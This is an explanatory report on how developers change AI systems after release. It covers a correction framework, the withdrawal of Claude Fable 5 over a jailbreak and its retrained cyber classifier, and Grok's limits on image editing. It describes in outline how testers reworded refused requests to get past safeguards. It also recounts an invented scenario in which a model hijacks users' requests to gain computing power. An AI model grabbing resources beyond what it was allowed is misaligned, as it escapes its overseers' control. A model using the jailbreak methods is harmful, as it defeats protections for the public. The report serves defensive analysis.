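# Changing AI Systems After Release to Reduce Theft, Misuse and Accidents

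## What can be changed in an AI system after release

A deployment correction is a change that a developer makes to a released AI model, or to people's access to it, in response to a danger discovered after release. The developer might ban an account, tighten a filter, retrain the model or take it off the market. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) named the idea in *Deployment corrections* and developed it for the most advanced language models, at a time when most work on dangerous models concerned testing before release. They argued that such tests miss some dangers, which appear only once a model meets real users and other software. A model can also grow more capable after release, when people find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. Makers of cars, chips and robots face a similar problem and respond with software updates and sometimes new parts.

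How far a correction reaches depends mostly on who holds the system. A hosted model runs on its provider's or a cloud partner's servers, and users reach it only through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send it requests). The provider can therefore change it once, and in principle everyone gets the change. A car or a chip belongs to its buyer, who may have to accept the update. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it answers, so each copy changes only if its holder wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that hosts can roll out a fix to all users, while developers of open-weight models can neither recall the copies nor guarantee that anyone adopts an update.

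### The layers and who controls them

| Layer | Typical change | Who can make it | Must the user cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and permissions | Ban a user, or admit only approved ones | Provider of a hosted model | No |
| Rate limits | Cap the prompts per hour | Provider | No |
| System prompt | Rewrite the model's standing instructions | Provider, or a business building on the model | No |
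| Safety classifier | Block a new kind of request | Provider or cloud host | No |
| Weights of a hosted model | Retrain, or return to an earlier version | Developer, through whoever hosts it | No |
| Weights of a downloaded model | Replace the file with a newer one | Whoever holds the copy | Yes, entirely |
| Device software | Send an update by network | Manufacturer | Often: the owner may have to accept it |
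| Firmware | Replace the low-level code | Manufacturer writes it, owner or operator usually installs it | Usually |
| Physical parts | Fit a new part | Workshop, technician or owner | Yes |

Accounts are the outermost layer. A provider can put individual users on a blocklist or admit only those on an allowlist. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (Matt O'Brien, AP, 2026) describes a case of allowlisting from June 2026. Anthropic had taken its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US government directive, then brought Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Permissions can also differ by age. *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* (CNA) reports that on 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced tighter limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons. The company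 may also pause the account of a user of any age after several chats that appear to fixate on violence. OpenAI identifies some teenagers by estimating their age, so the limits won't apply to those it mistakes for adults. Central control lets a provider make changes quickly, but OpenAI planned to begin this rollout over the following weeks.

A rate limit slows misuse but doesn't stop it, and it also slows honest users. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a provider places before each conversation. The provider can rewrite it without retraining the model and can restore the old wording just as easily, but the model may not follow the new instructions.

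A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. It can miss a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, or produce a false positive by blocking a harmless request. Developers can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, so it is well suited to quick repairs. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested five techniques for adapting defences to a new type of jailbreak after only a few examples of it, and included variations of each attack that a real attacker might devise. The techniques worked on that benchmark, but in practice the result also depends on how soon the provider notices the attack.

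Changing the weights alters a system most deeply. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method guided by people's ratings, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing its ability to produce them. The other option at this layer is a rollback to an earlier version of the system.

When several companies serve the same hosted model, a change to one company's service does not carry over to the others. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. They also found that Microsoft's cloud service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so two customers using the same model can have different safeguards.

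An over-the-air update changes a device's software over a network, so the owner does not have to take it to a workshop, but the device has to be online and the owner may postpone or refuse the update. Firmware is low-level software stored on a device to control its hardware. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that much firmware is permanent and that a device may receive few or no firmware updates in its lifetime. A retrofit is a physical part or function added to a product already in use. Retrofits are slow and expensive to roll out because someone has to handle every unit.

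### The deployment corrections framework

O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, drew on how computer-security teams handle break-ins to propose a set of measures for released models. The mildest restrict particular users or cap how often anyone can use the model. A developer can go further and restrict what the model does by filtering its outputs, shortening the text it can take into account at once, stopping customers from training it further, or limiting how far it acts without supervision. The developer can also forbid high-stakes uses or cut the model off from tools such as web browsing. The most drastic measure is shutdown, which ranges from withdrawing the model from the market to destroying it. Developers can combine these measures, for instance by letting outside auditors keep an ability that everyone else loses.

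The framework has four stages. During preparation, the developer works out how the model could cause a catastrophe, sets thresholds for responding, decides who has the authority to withdraw the model, and agrees on fallbacks with customers, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. During monitoring, it gathers signs of trouble from repeated tests, records of requests and answers, outside researchers and the news, and analysts separate real incidents from false alarms. During execution, the developer alerts the authorities and contains the harm, perhaps by disabling one account, and then removes the cause, which can take much longer. During recovery, it tests the repair, decides whether to restore service, and finds out why earlier checks failed.

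In one of the paper's invented scenarios, about 15% of a language model's answers between 1 and 2 a.m. bear no relation to the questions. Users mark so many answers unsatisfactory that they exceed a 3% limit, which automatically closes the service to all but a short list of essential customers. The security team discovers that requests about biology are replacing the ones customers sent, and concludes that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down completely, as the written plan allows. The team later learns that the model itself had hijacked the requests to gain computing power. The company will not replace it with an older version until it has checked that version for the same behaviour, since a rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault.

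All of these changes require the developer to still control access to the model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. They exclude openly released models from their framework because most of the restrictions could not be enforced on them. If a partner company holds the weights, they want the developer to require that company to carry out corrections too. They also want customer contracts to allow for corrections, so that a company does not restore a dangerous model to keep a promise of uninterrupted service.

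The proposal had little practical evidence behind it. Its two examples of shutdown were Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Galactica, a model that Meta withdrew after three days because it made things up. Neither had been around long enough for other businesses to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to hesitate more once a shutdown would break their customers' products and could lose them those customers to a less cautious rival. Thresholds are also hard to set. If they are too low, staff learn to ignore the alarms or the company withdraws a model needlessly, and if they are too high, a real catastrophe may not trigger anything.

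Parts of the framework have since spread. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats corrections as one layer in a wider system of overlapping defences. By March 2025, AI companies' safety policies commonly included restrictions on access and conditions for halting deployment, according to the evaluation group METR (2025). These commitments are not evidence that a company can act on them quickly. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes legally requiring providers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. *AIR* (2026) builds detection, containment and recovery into AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and has them write a new rule after each incident to prevent a repeat. When the researchers switched off the rule-writing, incidents recurred significantly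 more often.

### Five measures of a correction

Time to effect is the time between finding a problem and having the change work on affected systems. Diagnosis and testing may take most of that time for a hosted model, while reaching the owners takes most of it for a retrofit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, uses two related measures, time-to-contain and patch half-life. In computer security, patch half-life usually means the time until half of the vulnerable systems have received a repair, which is useful to know when the last few owners may never respond.

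Coverage is the share of affected systems that have received a change, and efficacy is the fall in harm among those systems. Test scores are a poor measure of efficacy. A classifier that blocks 90% of the jailbreaks in a test does not necessarily cut harm by 90%, because a determined attacker can try again and many of the blocked prompts would have caused no harm.

Reversibility is how readily the developer can undo a change, and it matters because a correction can itself do damage. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) says it depends on where the change is made. If the developer has attached a separate module and left the original model alone, removing the module undoes the change. If the change runs through the model's inner layers, the developer needs a complete saved copy of the earlier model. Even a saved copy does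 not guarantee a successful rollback. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which used AI agents with bodies as its test case, counted a rollback as successful only if it restored a safe, working state. The full system succeeded in 79.6% of attempts, compared with 58.3% when the researchers no longer checked that the system could recover from an update before admitting it.

Auditability is the extent to which outsiders can confirm that a change has happened and does what the developer describes. For devices, one tool is remote attestation, a signed statement from a device that proves its identity or the software it runs. *RFC 9334*, published by the internet standards body IETF, describes a general design for such checks. The device (the "attester") produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" checks that evidence against a policy, and a "relying party", such as a bank deciding whether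 to do business with that machine, acts on the result. The main developers offer users of hosted models nothing comparable. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published safety figures, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one that had been safety-tested.

### Coverage times efficacy

Suppose harm H is spread evenly across all systems, a share c of them has a fix, and the fix cuts harm on those systems by a share e. The fixed systems then account for cH(1 − e) and the rest for (1 − c)H, so total harm is H(1 − ce), a fall of a share ce. Public-health researchers use similar reasoning. The framework behind *Multisectoral, Combination HIV Prevention for Adolescent Girls and Young Women*, a study of a programme in Zambia, treats impact as the product of an interaction between reach, effectiveness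 and three other factors, including whether the effect lasts.

Suppose a company has sold 100,000 delivery robots, and thieves steal 1,000 a year. A software update that locks stolen robots reaches 70% of the fleet and cuts thefts of those robots by 60%, from 700 a year to 280. The other 300 thefts continue, so the total falls to 580, a drop of 42% (0.7 × 0.6). If the update took three months to arrive, it would prevent 315 thefts in the first year instead of 420.

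The formula holds only if the fix does not affect thefts of the other systems. Thieves who can tell the robots apart may simply pick the ones without the update. If half of the 420 prevented thefts move to those robots, the total is 790 and the real fall is 21%. Displacement also distorts estimates of efficacy. Thieves now take 4 in every 1,000 updated robots and 17 in every 1,000 of the others, so comparing the two groups gives an apparent efficacy of 76%. Multiplying that by the coverage gives a fall of about 54%, more than twice the true one. Comparing total thefts before and after the update avoids this mistake, though other causes may also have changed the total. The estimated fall can also be too low, because some thieves may give up on all the robots if they cannot tell which ones have the lock.

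Uneven risk causes a separate problem. If the 30% of robots without the update were in the neighbourhoods with the most theft and already accounted for half of all thefts, thefts would fall by only 30% (0.5 × 0.6), even with no displacement. Risk can be extremely uneven when AI models are deliberately misused, because the people most likely to refuse a safety update to a downloaded model include those who want to misuse it.

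Full coverage does not rule out displacement either. A developer may block a dangerous request for every user of a hosted model, but a blocked user can take it to a competitor's model or an open-weight one. O'Brien and colleagues raised this worry about open models that catch up with the closed model being corrected. Attackers can also adapt instead of moving elsewhere. If thieves learned to defeat the lock and its efficacy dropped from 60% to 20%, the fall in thefts would shrink from 42% to 14% with coverage unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same process in language models, where developers train against known attacks and attackers keep finding new ones.

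## Claude Fable 5: a hosted model withdrawn and returned with a stricter filter

Claude Fable 5 is a language model that the US company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, withdrew three days later after a government order, and brought back 19 days after that, on 1 July, with a stricter safety classifier. The company could cut off every user in one evening because it and its cloud partners hosted the model.

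Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose safeguards are supposed to block the most dangerous abilities. A jailbreak of Fable 5 might give the public the abilities Anthropic had decided to withhold.

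### The suspension and the return

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts, found a jailbreak within days of the release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June, in a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

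Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model without a government licence, wherever they were. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

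The suspension affected far more people than the order covered. Cutting off only foreign customers would have required knowing each customer's nationality, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. Reddie (2026) remarks in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

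Mythos 5 returned first. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, and allowed a list of organisations and their foreign employees to use the model without a licence. He also let Anthropic's foreign staff work with it. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day on Anthropic's own services, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

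### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly defended the government's position, saying that a trusted partner had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks also said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, other officials complain that the company did not take their request seriously enough, while a source close to Anthropic denies that its executives were hard to reach.

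Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that weaker models could do the same things. In its later tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic reports that every model it tried could reproduce that demonstration, and it names eight, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

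If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took nothing away from an attacker who knew of this jailbreak. But Anthropic is the only source for the comparison. It is also the only source for its 12 June claim that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and for its claim that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

Katie Moussouris appears to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report at the time, and she got it from Anthropic. She runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which she wrote, describes researchers working with code that contained either publicly known flaws or flaws they had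 planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request but cooperated when they reworded it. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris regarded this as ordinary defensive work that any capable model could do. She supports Anthropic's description of the technique, though her article reports no tests of her own on the weaker models.

There is still a case for the government's caution. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get round the safeguards, the company's own reasoning would support stopping the release. The strength of that case depends largely on what else the jailbreak could unlock. Amazon's researchers used it on known and planted flaws, which is weak evidence that it would help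 someone find serious unknown ones but does not rule that out. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos.

The order probably had other causes besides the jailbreak. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models without restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and was already fighting the Pentagon in court over this. Herrera and Nolan also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

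### Export control as a way to withdraw a model

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Rozenshtein writes that the department had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that the US government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

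Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports away from the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order nevertheless covered foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

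It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). But someone who uses a hosted model only sends prompts and receives answers, while the weights stay on the server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department issued opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

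Commerce might argue that giving a foreign company access to Fable 5 amounts to handing over the technology, because the company could train a copy on the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat ordinary programs that way. Showing a foreigner in the US a program's source code, which programmers write, can be a deemed export, but showing them the object code, which the computer runs, is not, even though an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source. Rozenshtein finds it more plausible that some of the model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might themselves count as technology, which the rules define to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, the government would also have to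 show that Anthropic's filter could not be trusted to stop them.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The letter's legal basis might not have survived a trial, but it took effect within hours because it threatened criminal and civil penalties and Anthropic chose to comply. A similar letter would have achieved little against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

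### How the cyber filter works

Much of cybersecurity is "dual use", meaning that the same skill helps both attackers and defenders. Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
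| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, responding to a break-in | Allow, though the classifier will block some by mistake |

When a classifier fires, the system tells the user and passes the request to a weaker model, which was Opus 4.8 at the relaunch. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

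A penetration tester under contract and a criminal may send the same request, and a classifier has no good way to distinguish them. For high-risk work, Anthropic therefore refuses both. The line between high and low risk also changes over time. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find today is classed as high-risk, but it becomes low-risk once competing models can find it too.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks, but it also blocks many more honest requests, because honest users send nearly all the requests. In a hypothetical million requests, 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of those while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000 honest requests. If a wider margin lets it catch 99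 but wrongly block 3%, it blocks about 30,000 honest requests. Stopping nine more harmful requests then means blocking about 25,000 more honest ones. That trade may be worth making if a single harmful request could help disable a power grid, but it is a poor one if the nine would have produced information already available in a textbook.

The margin also explains why Amazon's finding worried Anthropic so little. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier but unlocks only requests in the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

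In addition to using classifiers, the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. To find those patterns, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a requirement that it admits has hurt it with customers.

### The retrained classifier

Anthropic's fix was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, not jailbreaks in general. The announcement also does not give the number of attempts behind the figure, which readers would need to judge how reliable it is.

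The new classifier also produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged the increase but did not publish its size. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse at defence. If the 99% figure holds, she was wrong that it couldn't be fixed, but the extra mistaken blocks affect much the kind of work she had in mind.

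The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, tried both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is public only in Anthropic's words. Days after an early June executive order on AI security, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, the Center for AI Safety writes. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits CAISI with verifying the 99% rate, but Anthropic's announcement does not attribute that number to CAISI.

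How much harm the new classifier prevented depends on whether Anthropic or the government was right about the jailbreak. Every Fable 5 user got the classifier. But if the behaviour it blocks was routine defensive work, as Anthropic says, blocking it would reduce harm very little. Blocked requests also go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If the government was right that the technique opened the way to Mythos-level abilities, sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 makes sense, because it lacks those abilities.

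### How quickly classifiers can adapt

Retraining a classifier can be fast once someone has spotted an attack. The 2024 *Rapid Response* study got its best result by using a language model to write many variations of each observed jailbreak, then training a classifier on them. With one example of each kind of attack, this method cut the success rate more than 240-fold for attacks like those in the training set and more than 15-fold for attacks that differed from them. The smaller reduction for different attacks is a reason to expect attackers to respond by changing their method.

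Anthropic's current classifiers descend from a method it described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Developers write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. The rules might permit college chemistry homework and forbid instructions for making a chemical weapon. A language model then produces artificial examples that follow or break the rules, and the classifier learns from them. To change the filter, developers can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

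A prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers to find a universal jailbreak, but it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version did similarly well on artificial tests and raised refusals by only 0.38%. Anthropic reports in a 2026 account of the next generation that the first generation had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%.

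By January 2026, defenders seemed to be gaining on attackers. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer defences without finding a universal jailbreak, though they found narrower ones. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, developed a stronger automated attack method. In April, it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Before Fable 5's release, the institute needed only hours to develop a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange and days to extend it to longer tasks, according to CNAS, which cites Anthropic's documentation.

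Anthropic had its new cyber classifier in place within three weeks of Amazon's warning. That period also included talks in Washington and government testing, so training the classifier may have taken far less time. Even so, skilled testers can find a new jailbreak in hours. To learn of new jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic has invited researchers to submit them through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

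No amount of retraining will stop every hostile prompt. In June 2026, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can do so, according to Resilient Cyber. During the suspension, officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Anthropic could not have met that condition, and the government lifted the controls without it.

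### A severity scale for jailbreaks

If some jailbreaks will always exist, companies and governments need to agree on which ones justify withdrawing a model, and in June they had not. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

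A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of different attacks or targets it works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill attackers need to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it. The scores add up to a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

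Assessors may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it when a jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous output, when developers have no quick way to block the jailbreak, or when combining it with another weakness makes it worse. The rule prevents a company from getting the provisional level reduced, though the company can still influence the four scores that determine it.

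Anthropic's main example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find the flaw, the capability gain would have been high, because no other tool could find it. If the technique worked only on this vulnerability, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower the total. The rule about raising levels covers such a case, because it allows a higher rating for new, hard-to-find flaws in widely deployed software even when the technique is narrow. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because ordinary scanners detect Log4Shell and attackers no longer need the model to find it.

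At the other end of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). On Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably score zero for capability gain and so rate CJS-0, but the government disputed that point. With the scale, both sides would have known what to measure, but they would still have needed someone they both trusted to measure it.

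CNAS proposes that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and match the response to the measured risk, from a patch up to cutting off public access. Its four axes overlap with Anthropic's, but one of them, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also when the model carries out long tasks on its own.

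Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, raises a related objection based on experience with CVSS, the standard score for software vulnerabilities. CVSS rates a flaw without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected machine does. A jailbreak score could have the same problem, since the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter also prefers that an independent body run the scale, because companies that grade jailbreaks of their own models will struggle to be believed.

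### Loosening the biology filter

Fable 5's biology filter, by contrast, became less strict after launch. Anthropic at first blocked almost every biology question, because its assessments showed that the model could give significant help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic knew this would shut out many honest users, but the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months until a more precise filter was ready.

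Precise filtering is hard in biology because beneficial and dangerous work can look alike. Scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A malicious user can therefore present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

On 7 August Anthropic released a revised classifier, which it described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Over several weeks its staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 now answers more questions about laboratory results and symptoms,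 and gives doctors more help with clinical tasks. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

The 85% figure counts all fallbacks, whether the classifier triggered correctly or not, so it does not show what share of the remaining blocks are mistakes. Anthropic also did not publish a matching figure for dangerous requests that the looser classifier lets through. If too many get through, the company can tighten the classifier again.

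### Access by vetting

Vetting users is a way round the classifier's central weakness, which is that it cannot identify who is asking. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos models so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. The programme began in April 2026 with 12 partners, all US technology or financial firms, and then added about 40 US software companies.

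Herrera and Nolan report that the US government approved a further 111 organisations for the list, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. News reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut the firm off when the government asked. Even so, the *Washington Post* reported that the affair damaged officials' trust in Anthropic shortly before the Fable 5 dispute.

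Even approved defenders lost Mythos 5 on 12 June. Moussouris and other security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls, arguing that the order hindered people who fix software and did nothing to stop attackers. The 26 June exemption restored access for only some US organisations, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating to readmit the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

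Researchers outside such programmes have to work with the public filter. Penetration testers cannot use Fable 5 for much of their ordinary work, and Anthropic concedes that many users found its safeguards too broad. Resilient Cyber reports that asking Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks triggered a fallback to Opus 4.8. In biology, Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional research or drug development. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program instead gives verified professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

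## Grok: image-editing limits applied in stages

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to edit photographs of real people into sexualised images. X and xAI restricted Grok's image editing in two steps, on 9 and 14 January 2026. The companies hosted the model and controlled all access to it, but each step covered only some of the ways users could reach it.

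### The flood of images

Users could edit images with Grok in five ways. Anyone on X could tag the Grok account in a reply to someone's post, and the account would publish the edited image there. They could also use the edit button on each image on X, the Grok tab on X, or xAI's separate app or website. With these four methods, the edited image stayed out of the public feed unless the user posted it.

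Requests surged after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the Grok account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Estimates of how many images were sexualised depend on the definition. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women and found at least 41%, or 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, included men and children and put the share at 65%, or about three million. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, examined 20,000 images from around the turn of the year and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of them (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026).

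The Center's sample of 20,000 images also included 101 sexualised images of likely children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000 across the whole platform, The Decoder reports. With so few cases, sampling error alone could put the total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. Both statements can be true, because the Center also counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear.

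The companies had early warning. The Grok account apologised on 28 December for sexualised images of two young girls, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). On 3 January, Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The first restriction came 12 days after the apology. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a press report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which may help explain the delay.

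### The paywall

On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), the Grok account began telling users that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. Burgess reports in *X didn't fix Grok's 'undressing' problem* that the message linked to a subscription costing $395 a year, and that people were still making undressing images on X after the change.

The Verge (2026) tried three other routes with free accounts: the Grok tab, the app and the website. All three produced the images its reporters asked for, including a full "nudify". The edit button also still worked on X's desktop site and in its mobile apps, where users press and hold a picture to edit it. Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed this and concluded that X had only stopped Grok from posting harmful images itself. X declined to tell Ars Technica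 whether it was working to close the loopholes.

X later defended the paywall as a way to hold abusers accountable. Subscribers have given X their payment details, so the company or the police can trace them more easily than people with free accounts. That may deter some people, but a subscriber's request still goes to the same model and can produce the same picture. Someone also has to find the image before anyone can trace the subscriber, and the person in it may never learn that it exists.

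In AI Forensics' data, the share of the Grok account's images produced by verified accounts rose from 22% before the paywall to nearly 100% afterwards. The paywall could therefore have removed at most about 78% of the earlier volume, even if no free users subscribed.

### The block on revealing edits

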